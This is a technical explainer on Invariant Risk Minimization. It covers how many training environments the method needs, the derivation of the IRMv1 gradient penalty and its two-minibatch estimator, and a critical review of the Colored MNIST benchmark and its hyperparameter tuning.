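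Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the matrices Eᵉ[XXᵀ] that violate the second condition, general position, form a set of measure zero, so a random choice would almost never produce them. But real environments are not chosen at random, and the regression with two inputs already violates the condition at rank 1. For x = (1, 0), the vector is (s, 0) for every value of s, so all the vectors lie on one line no matter how many environments there are. IRM still isolates X₁ in that regression, so general position is sufficient for success but not necessary. The violation is harmful in the half-and-half example, where the vector for x = (−½, ½), the difference between the two predictors, is zero in every training environment. Environments that differ in only one respect are common in practice, and the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

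### One environment for each spurious dimension, and one more

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski obtain a sharper result on the number of environments needed, using a classification model. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the invariant features are Gaussian with the same distribution in every environment, and the label sets the sign of their mean. The spurious features are also Gaussian, but their means and common variance depend on the environment. All the features are effects of the label in this model, so "invariant" no longer means "causal". If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies the constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. If there are only as many environments as spurious dimensions, or fewer, a representation that uses spurious features can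 satisfy the constraint and have a lower risk than the invariant predictor. Their result for nonlinear representations is more pessimistic.

A small calculation with two training environments, A and B, shows where the count comes from. It uses two spurious features, U₁ and U₂, combined into h = 0.2U₁ + 0.6U₂.

| Environment | Means of U₁ and U₂ when Y = 1 | Variance of each | Mean of h when Y = 1 | Variance of h given Y | Log-odds of Y = 1 | Accuracy of the sign of h |
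|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 5h | 94% |
| B | 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 5h | 99% |
| A with signs reversed | −2 and −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | −5h | 6% |

The log-odds equal h times twice its mean, divided by its variance. They agree in A and B because the weights 0.2 and 0.6 make the mean of h equal to the variance of the features in each environment. This condition gives one linear equation per environment, with one unknown weight per spurious feature. A solution exists if the environments' mean vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many spurious features as environments. With a third environment, the two weights generally could not satisfy all three equations.

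The IRM objective favors including h. Given the label, h is independent of the invariant features, so its log-odds add to theirs. The sum is the same function in A and B, and it predicts better than the invariant features alone. A problem with three environments and hundreds of spurious dimensions is well within the range where such solutions exist.

The limit also holds when the spurious features have unequal variances. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) give these features covariances with a random component. Each environment then restricts the weights to an ellipsoid through the origin, like the ellipses of the regression. They use topology to prove that if there are no more environments than spurious dimensions, the ellipsoids almost always also meet at a point other than the origin, which is an invariant predictor built from spurious features alone.

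Other methods need fewer environments because they assume more. Chen and colleagues assume that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label, and match covariances on a fresh group of environments in each round. The number of environments they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) uses covariances and needs only a constant number of environments, while its variant based on means needs a number that grows linearly. The extended version, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023), gives the number for the variant based on means as one more than the number of spurious dimensions.

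Fan and colleagues show that two environments can be enough if the method selects whole variables rather than mixing them. They require every set of variables that includes one that is spurious in the pooled data to have different best linear coefficients in at least two environments. In the example with A and B, linear regressions on U₁, on U₂ and on both all give different coefficients in the two environments, so a method of this kind would reject the spurious features. Only the mixture h would pass the test. Selecting whole variables helps with gene expression levels or survey answers, but hardly with pixels. It also tends to be slow, since thirty variables already have more than a billion subsets, and *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) notes that existing general methods rely on exhaustive searches.

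A more recent result, in *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026), also needs only two auxiliary environments, provided that all noise terms in the system shift. The half-and-half example does not meet this condition because N_Y and N₂ keep the same variance throughout.

### Worst-case risk and the comparison with ordinary training

These theorems concern predictors that satisfy the constraint. Toyota and Fukumizu prove that, under certain conditions on the training distributions and the dimension of the feature space, the solution of the complete bi-level problem has the lowest possible maximum risk over all environments, including unseen ones. Some condition on the training distributions is necessary, because in the half-and-half example the exact IRM solution has a higher worst-case risk than X₁.

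*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), by Ahuja, Wang and others, compares ERM and IRM by sample complexity, the number of examples a method needs to come within a given distance of the desired predictor. If the expected label given the full input is the same in every environment, the two methods need similar amounts of data. If the inputs include effects of the label, or a hidden variable influences both input and label, ERM remains biased however much data it gets, as in the regression. Under the paper's assumptions, IRM is still guaranteed to come close to the desired predictor with a finite sample. The case for IRM is therefore strongest where the spurious features contain information about the label that the invariant features lack.

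Image classification often differs because the animal's shape alone determines the label. Ahuja and colleagues examine this case with an invariant input and a spurious input that are both 0 or 1. The label equals the invariant input, and the spurious input usually matches it, at a rate that varies between environments. A linear classifier with weights 1 and 0.9 and a threshold of 0.95 classifies all four combinations correctly. It has zero error in every training environment, so it satisfies the IRM constraint when the loss counts mistakes, and even infinitely many such environments would not rule it out. But if the spurious input is −1 in a new environment, the classifier gives an example with invariant input 1 a score of 0.1 and therefore the wrong label.

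"Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" proves an impossibility result for linear classification. If the invariant features in training are bounded and a gap separates the two classes, several boundaries fit the training data perfectly, and the data do not determine which one generated the labels. Every algorithm then fails in some admissible new environment. Linear regression avoids this problem because a line's values in one region determine its values everywhere else. In classification, a guarantee requires that the invariant features in new environments take values that also occurred in training.

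## How the exact problem becomes the IRMv1 gradient penalty

Gradient descent needs an objective that improves in small steps, and the IRM constraint does not provide one: a classifier either is optimal in every environment or it is not. Arjovsky and colleagues get from the constraint to a usable objective through a series of replacements. The first turns the constraint into a cost:

L(Φ, w) = Σₑ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)]

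D measures how far w is from being the best classifier on Φ in environment e. The penalty weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much D counts relative to the risk. D must be zero when w is optimal, and it must vary smoothly with Φ so that its gradient gives a direction for improving Φ.

### Why the distance to the best classifier fails

An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the best classifier for the environment. If w is linear and the loss is squared error, the best classifier has a formula:

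wᵉ = Eᵉ[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ Eᵉ[ΦY]

Arjovsky and colleagues test this choice on the three-variable regression. They use the representation Φ(x) = (x₁, c·x₂), where c scales the spurious input X₂, and the classifier w = (1, 0), which uses only the first feature. At c = 0 the representation discards X₂, as it should, and w is optimal in every environment. A good penalty would therefore guide c toward 0.

For any other c, the best classifier can undo the scaling. The best coefficients on X₁ and X₂ are 1/(s + 1) and s/(s + 1), so the best weights on the two features are 1/(s + 1) and s/((s + 1)c). The squared distance from (1, 0) is then

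(s/(s + 1))²·(1 + 1/c²)

This distance grows without bound as c approaches 0, because the best classifier puts a very large weight on the second feature when that feature is small. At c = 0 the second feature is constant and its weight no longer matters, so (1, 0) is itself a best classifier and the distance is zero. The distance is therefore discontinuous at the solution, and following its gradient downhill doesn't lead there.

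| c | Squared distance | Squared distance, ridge regression | Least-squares violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 2.77 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.45 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 10,000 |

(All values are for s = 10.)

Starting from c = 1, gradient descent on the distance would increase c and give X₂ more weight. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the distance as approaching zero for large c. With these variables it levels off at (s/(s + 1))², or 0.83, but gradient descent still moves c in the wrong direction.

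The third column shows an attempt to fix this with ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights, here equal to their squared length. The penalty stops the best classifier from compensating without limit. This removes the jump at c = 0, but a hill remains at about c = 0.3, and a search that starts beyond it still moves away from the solution. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that even severe regularization did not fix the problem.

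### Checking the equations without solving them

The trouble comes from the matrix inverse in the formula. The best classifier is the solution of the least-squares equations Eᵉ[ΦΦᵀ]w = Eᵉ[ΦY], and one can test whether a given w satisfies them without solving them. The second candidate for D is the squared difference between the two sides:

D_lin(w, Φ, e) = ‖Eᵉ[ΦΦᵀ]w − Eᵉ[ΦY]‖²

In the example, the left side is (s, cs) and the right side is (s, 2cs). They differ by cs in the second entry, so the violation is c²s². This is quadratic in c with its minimum at c = 0, as the last column of the table shows, so descent from any c leads to the solution.

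The same classifiers are optimal under both measures, which differ only in how they weight deviations from the optimum. The difference between the two sides of the normal equations equals Eᵉ[ΦΦᵀ](w − wᵉ). When c is small, the second entry of w − wᵉ is very large, but the matrix entries that multiply it are small enough to cancel the growth. The violation is zero exactly when w minimizes the risk, even if the matrix has no inverse. It is a polynomial in Φ and w but is generally not convex, so a search can still end in a local minimum.

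### Fixing the classifier

If the search can change both Φ and w, it can shrink the new penalty without changing the predictions or the risk. For example, dividing every feature by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 shrinks the difference between the two sides of the equations by a factor of 1,000 and the penalty by a factor of a million. Rescaling can therefore bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero for any predictor, including one that depends heavily on X₂.

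Rosenfeld and colleagues analyze a version of the objective that keeps a trained classifier and penalizes the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to that classifier. They correctly note that if the lower-level problem is convex, a penalty of exactly zero is equivalent to the constraint. With a linear classifier, however, the same rescaling makes the penalty tiny without making it zero.

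Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w in advance. The model can still express the same predictors, because Φ can include any invertible transformation of its features. Suppose Φ outputs two scores for an animal, one for its legs and one for its neck, and w weights them 2 and 3. A new representation can output 2 × legs + 3 × neck as its first feature and the neck score as its second. The classifier (1, 0) on this representation makes the same predictions as before. The same construction works for any nonzero fixed w, so only Φ needs to be trained.

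With w = (1, 0), the prediction uses only the first feature. The other features still affect the penalty, which checks whether the classifier would do better by using them. In the example with c, this check produces the c²s² term. The next replacement drops the other features, so Φ outputs a single number, which is multiplied by the fixed scalar w = 1.0. Arjovsky and colleagues call this scalar a "dummy" classifier. Training never changes it, and it has no effect on the prediction. It is used only to check whether a slightly different value would have been better.

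### The orthogonality theorem

As with an unrestricted Φ, the reduction to a scalar does not change which linear predictors count as invariant, by a theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues. Let v be the coefficients of a linear predictor, and let the risk in each environment be a convex and differentiable function of them. Then v consists of some linear representation and a classifier that is optimal on it in every environment if and only if

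v·∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 for every environment e

In words, the coefficient vector is orthogonal to the gradient of its own risk in each environment.

For one direction, suppose v = Φᵀw and w is optimal in every environment. Then the derivative of the risk with respect to w, Φ∇Rᵉ(v), is zero, and multiplying by wᵀ gives v·∇Rᵉ(v) = 0. For the other direction, suppose v·∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment. As in the earlier argument about scalar classifiers, let Φ = vᵀ and w = 1, so that Φ outputs the finished prediction. The derivative of the risk with respect to w is then v·∇Rᵉ(v), which is zero, so by convexity w = 1 is optimal in every environment.

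The condition ignores any part of the gradient perpendicular to v, as the predictor X₁ shows. At v = (1, 0), the gradient of the risk in the regression is (0, −2s). Giving X₂ some weight would lower the risk, and ERM follows this gradient. But the gradient is perpendicular to v, so rescaling X₁ does not lower the risk, and the condition holds at every s.

The theorem also identifies the higher-rank representations Φ that support the same predictor. The null space of Φ must contain all the risk gradients and be orthogonal to v. For X₁, the gradients all lie along the X₂ axis, so Φ must keep only X₁. If there were ten inputs and the gradients spanned only three dimensions, a Φ of rank 7 could support the predictor. The linear generalization theorem needs fewer environments when the rank of Φ is higher.

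With squared error, each environment's condition is a quadratic equation whose solutions form an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid passes through the origin and the environment's own least-squares solution, and its center is halfway between them. With one environment, the ERM solution therefore always satisfies the condition. With more environments, a solution must lie on all of their ellipsoids. With ten inputs and two environments, there is usually an eight-dimensional set of solutions, and the risk term determines which one is selected.

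In the regression, the two ellipses meet only at the zero predictor and (1, 0), as calculated earlier, so these are the only linear predictors with zero penalty in both environments.

### The final objective

So far the penalty is specific to squared error. The last replacement uses the fact that the least-squares violation is, up to a constant factor, the squared derivative of the risk with respect to the classifier. A derivative exists for any smooth loss, so the same expression also works for classification. The result is IRMv1:

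minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·|∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1.0|² ] over Φ

Φ is now the complete predictor. If f(X) is its output, the derivative in environment e is

- 2·Eᵉ[(f(X) − Y)·f(X)] for squared error,
- Eᵉ[(σ(f(X)) − Y)·f(X)] for logistic loss, where Y is 0 or 1 and f(X) is the log-odds.

(Some papers define squared error with a factor of ½, which removes the 2 and makes the penalty four times smaller. A value of λ from one paper may therefore not carry over to another.)

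*An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) describes the penalty as capturing how much locally rescaling the output would improve it. A positive derivative in an environment means the outputs there are too large, and a negative one means they are too small. For example, a model might recognize cows and camels by the background alone and always report the same confidence. If the background indicates the correct animal in 80% of photographs from one country and 90% from another, ERM on equal amounts of data from each makes the model 85% confident, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.73 in favor of its answer. The derivative is then +0.087 in the first country, where the model is overconfident, and −0.087 in the second.

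The two derivatives add up to zero, so ERM leaves the model unchanged. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding, so they cannot cancel, and the total penalty is 0.015. No other nonzero confidence in the background would make the penalty zero, because it would have to be 80% in one country and 90% in the other.

A zero derivative shows that w = 1.0 minimizes the risk only if every stationary point of the risk is a minimum. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, warn that in deep learning the risk is usually non-convex in the classifier, so a zero gradient could mark a maximum. This concern applies if w is a network with several layers, but not if w is a scalar multiplier and the loss is squared or logistic. Those losses are convex in the output, and the output w·f(X) is linear in w, so the risk is convex in w however complicated Φ is. Even then,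 a zero derivative establishes only scalar invariance, not exact invariance.

With more than two classes, the model has one output per class, and there are two versions of the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues multiply all outputs by the same scalar, which gives one derivative per environment. Choe and colleagues give each output its own multiplier, fixed at 1, and penalize the squared length of the resulting vector of derivatives. The second version is stricter because it also penalizes errors that can cancel in the single derivative, such as scores that are too large for cows and too small for camels.

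### How large the penalty weight has to be

Kamath and colleagues point out that IRMv1 is ERM at λ = 0 and enforces scalar invariance as a hard constraint at λ = ∞. The regression shows that the transition between the two can be slow as λ increases.

| Predictor | Derivative at s = 10 | Derivative at s = 20 | Summed penalty | Summed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
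| ½X₁ | −5 | −10 | 125 | 37.5 |
| Pooled (ERM) | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0.69 | 1.88 |

The predictor ½X₁ uses only the cause of Y, yet its penalty is about 180 times that of the pooled predictor, which relies almost entirely on X₂. By design, the penalty responds to outputs on the wrong scale, and ½X₁ is badly scaled in both environments, while the pooled predictor is only slightly off in each. A small penalty therefore doesn't show that a predictor makes little use of spurious features.

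X₁ has a much higher risk than the pooled predictor, so it scores better only when λ exceeds about 41. Even then, neither minimizes the objective. The best linear predictor is roughly 0.70X₁ + 0.50X₂ at λ = 70, 0.94X₁ + 0.20X₂ at λ = 1,700 and 0.98X₁ + 0.10X₂ at λ = 16,000. To halve the remaining coefficient on X₂, λ has to be eight or nine times larger, because near X₁ the penalty grows only with the fourth power of that coefficient. Arjovsky and colleagues' published example program for a similar regression multiplies the risk by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to λ = 100,000.

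The fourth power in this regression comes from the two ellipses touching at X₁ instead of crossing. A similar effect can occur in neural networks when a feature's weight is the product of two trained parameters, as in a simple two-layer network. The squared-error penalty on that feature alone then has no term below fourth order in those parameters. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) compares penalties by their lowest-order terms. In its analysis, quadratic terms can eliminate a spurious feature at a finite penalty strength, while quartic terms shrink the feature gradually and never remove it completely.

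A larger λ can also reduce accuracy. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes a text classification task in which actors' names are the spurious feature. Raising λ from 10 to 100 cut a measure of the model's sensitivity to the names from 0.146 to 0.049, but accuracy on data with a shifted distribution fell from 74.5% to 70.4%. For positive examples, the strongest penalty reversed the sign of the model's response to the names instead of just removing it. Developers often begin with a small λ and raise it during training.

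### The algorithm

In training, averages over minibatches (small random samples of the data) stand in for the exact risks and derivatives. The algorithm is as follows:

```
choose a penalty weight λ and initial parameters for f
repeat until training ends:
    total = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw two separate minibatches, A and B, from e
        risk    = average loss of f over A and B together
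        gA      = derivative of the average loss of w·f on A, at w = 1
        gB      = derivative of the average loss of w·f on B, at w = 1
        penalty = gA × gB
        total   = total + risk + λ × penalty
    update the parameters of f by one gradient step on total
return f
```

The last line of the loop differentiates an expression that already contains a derivative, so the software has to keep a record of how it computed gA and gB. Because w is a single number, this adds little computation to each step.

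The combined gradient can move individual predictions in an unexpected direction. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) shows that, for logistic regression in an environment with a single example, the IRMv1 gradient is the ordinary gradient times a coefficient that can become negative. Suppose the label is 1, the model gives it log-odds of 0.5 and λ is 10. The coefficient is then −1.6, and the step makes the correct answer less likely. The penalty is positive here because doubling the log-odds would reduce the loss, and it is smaller near log-odds of zero, where rescaling has no effect. In an environment with many examples, the penalty uses their average derivative, so the effect is less direct.

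### Why the penalty needs two minibatches

Squaring the derivative from a single minibatch is simpler, but the result is too large on average because the derivative estimate is noisy, even if that estimate is correct on average. The excess equals the variance of the derivative across examples divided by the size of the minibatch. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017) proves the corresponding formula for a gradient penalty in a different kind of model.

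The excess matters because it differs between predictors and is largest for the noisiest ones. In the regression, the predictor X₁ has an average derivative of zero, but the derivative for a single example has a variance of 400 at s = 10 and 1,600 at s = 20. With minibatches of 100, the naive penalty for X₁ therefore averages 4 + 16 = 20. For the pooled predictor it averages only 2.9, of which 0.69 is the true penalty. The naive estimate therefore ranks the two predictors in the wrong order unless the minibatches contain more than about 2,600 examples.

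Multiplying the derivatives from two independent minibatches removes the excess, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. MarrLab's *Trainer IRM*, a page of software documentation, describes the common shortcut of splitting one minibatch in half. The resulting estimate is noisy. Splitting the 100 examples at s = 10 this way gives an estimated penalty for X₁ that averages zero but has a standard deviation of 8 and is often negative. Subtracting an estimate of the excess from the naive square, an option *The Numerics of GANs* also mentions, gives an unbiased estimate too and lowers the standard deviation to about 5.7.

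Researchers in other fields also use the product of two half-batches and have run into the same negative values. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) uses it to measure the size of gradients in language model training, and replaces negative estimates with zero before taking a square root. *Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* (2026) notes that cutting estimates off at zero can stabilize training but brings back some bias.

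Squaring each example's derivative before averaging would be even worse. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that this gives an upper bound on the IRMv1 penalty, and uses the bound because its method requires a penalty that is linear in the data distribution. The bound can be very loose. At s = 10, it is 400 for X₁, whose true penalty is zero, and 73 for the pooled predictor.

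The formula that Arjovsky and colleagues print for the two-minibatch estimate pairs the examples of the two minibatches and adds the products of their derivatives, but mistakenly doesn't divide by the number of pairs. With minibatches of 100, the penalty is therefore 100 times too large. Their example program is correct because it averages the derivatives within each minibatch before multiplying. Anyone who implements the printed formula effectively trains with a larger λ than intended, and that λ changes with the minibatch size.

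## The Colored MNIST experiment

The three-variable regression has only two inputs, so it cannot show whether IRMv1 works for a neural network that has to find its own features in pixels. To test this, Arjovsky and colleagues built a small image classification task from MNIST, a standard collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits. They colored each digit red or green so that color predicts the label better than shape does in the training data, and they reversed the relation between color and label in the test data.

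### How each image gets its label and color

1. Digits from 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and digits from 5 to 9 get the preliminary label 1.
2. The final label equals the preliminary label with probability 75%. Otherwise it takes the opposite value.
3. The color matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0), except that with probability p it takes the opposite value.

The environments differ only in p, which is 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. The digit corresponds to X₁ in the regression because it is a cause of the label, and the color corresponds to X₂ because it is an effect of the label. Changing p changes only the equation for the color, so even reversing the correlation between color and label at test time counts as a valid intervention in the causal argument.

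The random flips in step 2 are essential because, without them, the shape would determine the label completely, and minimizing training error would lead a network to learn the shape. With the flips, a classifier that recognizes every digit correctly reaches only 75% accuracy. The flips don't limit the color in the same way, because the color depends on the label after the flip and so contains information about the label that the digit lacks. For example, the label of a green 7 has probably been changed to 0. The theoretical case for IRM is strongest in this situation.

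The expected counts per 1,000 images follow from multiplying the probabilities:

| Which cue indicates the correct label | Training, p = 0.1 | Training, p = 0.2 | Test, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shape and color | 675 | 600 | 75 |
| Shape only | 75 | 150 | 675 |
| Color only | 225 | 200 | 25 |
| Neither | 25 | 50 | 225 |

A rule that uses only the shape is right 75% of the time in every column. A rule that uses only the color is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments (85% on average) and 10% of the time at test.

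Using shape and color together is no more accurate on the training data than using color alone. When the two cues conflict, color predicts the label correctly in 425 of 650 training cases, so the best classifier always follows color. Shape affects only how confident that classifier should be, about 94% when the cues agree and 65% when they conflict. ERM's ideal accuracy on this task is therefore 85% in training and 10% at test.

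Minimizing the loss in the worst training environment does not help either, because color predicts the label correctly 80% of the time even there. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* and measured a test accuracy of 22.3%.

### The original results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained one network with ERM, one with IRMv1, and one with ERM on uncolored images. They called the third an oracle because it cannot use the color. The uncertainties are standard deviations over ten runs, and the last two rows are the calculated benchmarks.

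| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on uncolored images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Perfect shape rule | 75 | 75 |
| Perfect color rule | 85 | 10 |

The ERM network relied mainly on color. Its training accuracy is above 85%, higher than any rule based on shape and color can reach, so it must also have memorized some of the randomly flipped labels. Its test accuracy is somewhat higher than the pure color rule's because it used shape in some of the cases where shape and color conflicted.

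IRMv1's accuracy was about 17 points lower than that of empirical risk minimization in training and about 50 points higher at test. The drop in accuracy from training to test roughly measures how much a model uses color. The drop is 75 points for a rule that uses only color and zero for a rule that uses only shape. For IRMv1 it is 3.9 points, which suggests that the model still used color slightly.

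This remaining influence explains only part of the gap to the oracle. The expected accuracy of any fixed classifier is linear in p, so we can estimate that the IRMv1 network would score about 69% at p = 0.5, where the color contains no information. That is still about four points below the oracle. The IRMv1 network therefore seems to recognize the digits less well than the oracle, in addition to still using the color somewhat.

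Arjovsky and colleagues also checked invariance directly by grouping the images by the network's output and plotting the fraction with label 1 in each group, separately for each environment. The curves should coincide for an invariant predictor. The curves for IRMv1 were closer together than those for ERM, but they separated at extreme outputs. The researchers suspected that too few images had such outputs to estimate the differences there, let alone remove them. The curves also had shapes that a linear classifier cannot always express, so scalar invariance would not guarantee exact invariance on this task.

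### The network and its settings

The text of the original paper does not give the size of the network, the penalty weight or the way the researchers chose them. Later work on the same benchmark fills in part of this. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, two of whom are also authors of the IRM paper, describe a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 390 units. Its input is an image of 14 by 14 pixels with two color channels, or 392 numbers. The color is thus very easy to detect, since a network only has to compare the total brightness of the two channels. Each training environment contains 25,000 images, and each training step uses all of them. The optimizer is Adam with a learning rate of 0.0005, and a small penalty on the squared size of the weights discourages overfitting. (Its strength is 0.0011 in the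 main text and 0.0001 in the appendix.)

The penalty weight λ has to be large, and we can calculate a lower limit for the ideal predictors. The best combination of shape and color has a summed logistic risk of 0.71 over the two training environments, compared with 1.12 for the shape rule, but its IRMv1 penalty is only 0.0067. The shape rule therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective only when λ exceeds about 62. As in the regression, removing most of the spurious feature requires a much larger λ. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou searched over five values from 1,000 to 100,000 for IRMv1.

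Krueger and colleagues ran a random search that they describe as similar to the one by Arjovsky and colleagues. They sampled λ between 100 and 1,000,000 and the width of the hidden layers between 128 and 4,096. They also varied the learning rate, the weight penalty, the length of training and the number of steps before λ rises to its full value.

### Did test results inform the choice?

Choosing settings by validation accuracy alone will always favor the wrong model on this task, because the color rule is more accurate than the shape rule in both training environments. On held-out images from both environments, the color rule scores 85% and the shape rule 75%, so a developer who picks the settings with the highest accuracy gets a model that uses color. Training on one environment and validating on the other gives the same outcome. The color rule scores 80% or 90%, depending on which environment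 is left out, and the shape rule again scores 75%.

Arjovsky and colleagues did not say how they chose their settings for Colored MNIST, although in a separate experiment on synthetic regressions they used one of the three training environments to choose λ. The available evidence suggests that they used test results for Colored MNIST. Krueger and colleagues kept the original settings and replaced only the penalty, and they warn in the caption of their results table that some of its accuracies come from tuning on the test set. Since they report no new tuning for that comparison, the warning most likely applies to the original settings.

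Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, later argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that choosing them on the test environment is not a valid way to benchmark. They accept this as a stepping stone in research if the researchers disclose it and limit their access to the test data. They also found that the choice of selection rule strongly affected IRM's accuracy on their own version of Colored MNIST.

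Tuning on the test environment does not by itself explain why IRMv1 outperforms ERM. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou selected the settings of all their methods by test accuracy, remarking that the small size of the dataset makes this hard to avoid. ERM still reached only 27.3%, while IRMv1 reached 68.9% when it started from a network pretrained with ERM. The penalty therefore does something that better-chosen ERM settings cannot. These results show that some settings of IRMv1 lead to a shape-based network, but not that a developer could find those settings without labeled data from a reversed environment.

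The problem persists in recent work. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes tuning hyperparameters on a separate validation set from the test environment, where p = 0.9, to avoid data leakage. This prevents the same images from being used for both tuning and testing, but the tuning still favors settings that do well when the colors are reversed. *GRIT* (2025) describes a stricter separation of the images, which divides the digits between training and evaluation before coloring them and reserves MNIST's 10,000 official test digits for the final evaluation.

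### The trouble with a single test environment

Even without tuning, accuracy at p = 0.9 can be misleading. A rule that always predicts the opposite of what the color indicates scores 15% in training and 90% at test, compared with 75% for the perfect shape rule. A model that slightly follows this rule can therefore look more invariant than one that ignores color. Krueger and colleagues guarded against this in their random search by counting a run as successful only if its training accuracy was higher than its test accuracy.

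In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested each model at 19 values of p, from 0.05 to 0.95, and reported the average accuracy and the gap between the best and worst environments. Because accuracy is linear in p, the average estimates accuracy when color is uninformative, and the gap measures reliance on color in either direction.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Gap between best and worst (points) |
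|---|---|---|
| Perfect shape rule (calculated) | 75 | 0 |
| Perfect color rule (calculated) | 50 | 90 |
| ERM | 49.2 | 90.7 |
| IRMv1 | 67.1 | 3.4 |
| ERM on uncolored images | 73.4 | 0.3 |

The broader test confirms the original finding for IRMv1, whose gap is less than a twentieth of ERM's. A variant of IRM that trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages their outputs beat IRMv1 at p = 0.9 but did worse at values below 0.4, and its gap was 8.8 points. The variant's accuracy apparently rose as the color became more misleading, which means its predictions leaned slightly against the color. This raised its score on the conventional test.

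*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* tests its own variant of the task in a similar range of environments, including one like the training data, three with a reversed color effect and one in which color has no effect. For each environment, it reports how far a method falls short of the best possible accuracy, so an advantage in the reversed environments cannot hide a loss elsewhere.

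### Changing the environments

The training environments differ by only ten percentage points in how often color matches the label. Choe and colleagues varied this difference in their empirical study of IRMv1 and found that the method works better when the spurious correlation differs more between environments.

The reason is that the penalty shrinks as the environments become more similar. When the color is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, a model that uses only the color has a penalty of 0.015, as calculated earlier for image backgrounds. At 75% and 95%, the penalty is four times as large, and at 84% and 86% it is only 0.0006. A developer could compensate for a small difference with a larger λ, but that would also amplify the chance differences between samples that affect the estimated penalty.

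Choe and colleagues also let the relation between digit and label vary slightly, so that no feature was perfectly invariant. IRMv1 still learned an approximately invariant predictor, which is encouraging for practical use because real relations are rarely identical in two places. They also adapted the method to more than two classes and found similar behavior in a text classification task with the same design. The effect therefore does not depend on images, although the researchers had again added the spurious feature themselves.

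Krueger and colleagues made the environments differ in a further respect: how common each kind of image is. They tried three versions.

- **Class imbalance:** the low digits are more common in one environment than in the other.
- **Digit imbalance:** particular digits within each class are more common in one environment, and the digits 0 and 5 are absent.
- **Color imbalance:** red and green each come in two versions, whose frequencies differ between environments.

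The exact IRM objective permits such differences, but at strong imbalances, none of 340 random combinations of settings brought IRMv1's test accuracy above 50%. Krueger and colleagues' alternative, which penalizes differences in risk between environments, succeeded in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials in the three versions. Those rates are also low, even though any result better than guessing counted as a success. The balanced mix of digits in the original task therefore seems to have made it considerably easier.

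Even in a balanced design, environments still differ in their digit images and random label flips. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* describes a version of a related MNIST task without these differences. It has four training environments and uses a visual marker as the spurious feature. Every environment contains the same digit images with the same flipped labels, so only the marker varies. The results are consistent with several methods suppressing the marker and keeping the digit over a wide range of penalty strengths. Real environments rarely contain identical cases, so this version is best understood as a test of the penalties under ideal conditions.

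### Other methods that could pass the same test

A good score on Colored MNIST does not show that a method looks for invariance in the sense of IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves point out that one could in principle solve the task by matching the distribution of features within each class. Among images with the label 1, the mix of digits is the same in every environment, while the share of red images is 90% in one training environment and 80% in the other. Such matching therefore rejects color and accepts shape. It would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments. (Matching without regard to class, as in the original domain-adversarial method, would not reject color, since about half of the images are red in every environment.)

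A method can also succeed without comparing environments in this way, because of the order in which networks learn features. Color is the easiest feature to learn and shape the next easiest, so a method that discards whatever a network learns first will end up using shape, the correct feature. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou tested this with Inverse Colored MNIST, which changes the noise levels to make shape the better predictor. A method designed to use the second-easiest feature fell from 70.9% on the original task to 51.0% on the inverse one. IRMv1, trained on fixed features prepared by a separate procedure, scored 69.9% on the original and 80.3% on the inverse, while ERM on the same features scored 35.6% and 71.7%. IRMv1's advantage here does not depend on shape being the weaker predictor, but its reliance on specially prepared features makes this weaker evidence for the method as developers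 normally use it.

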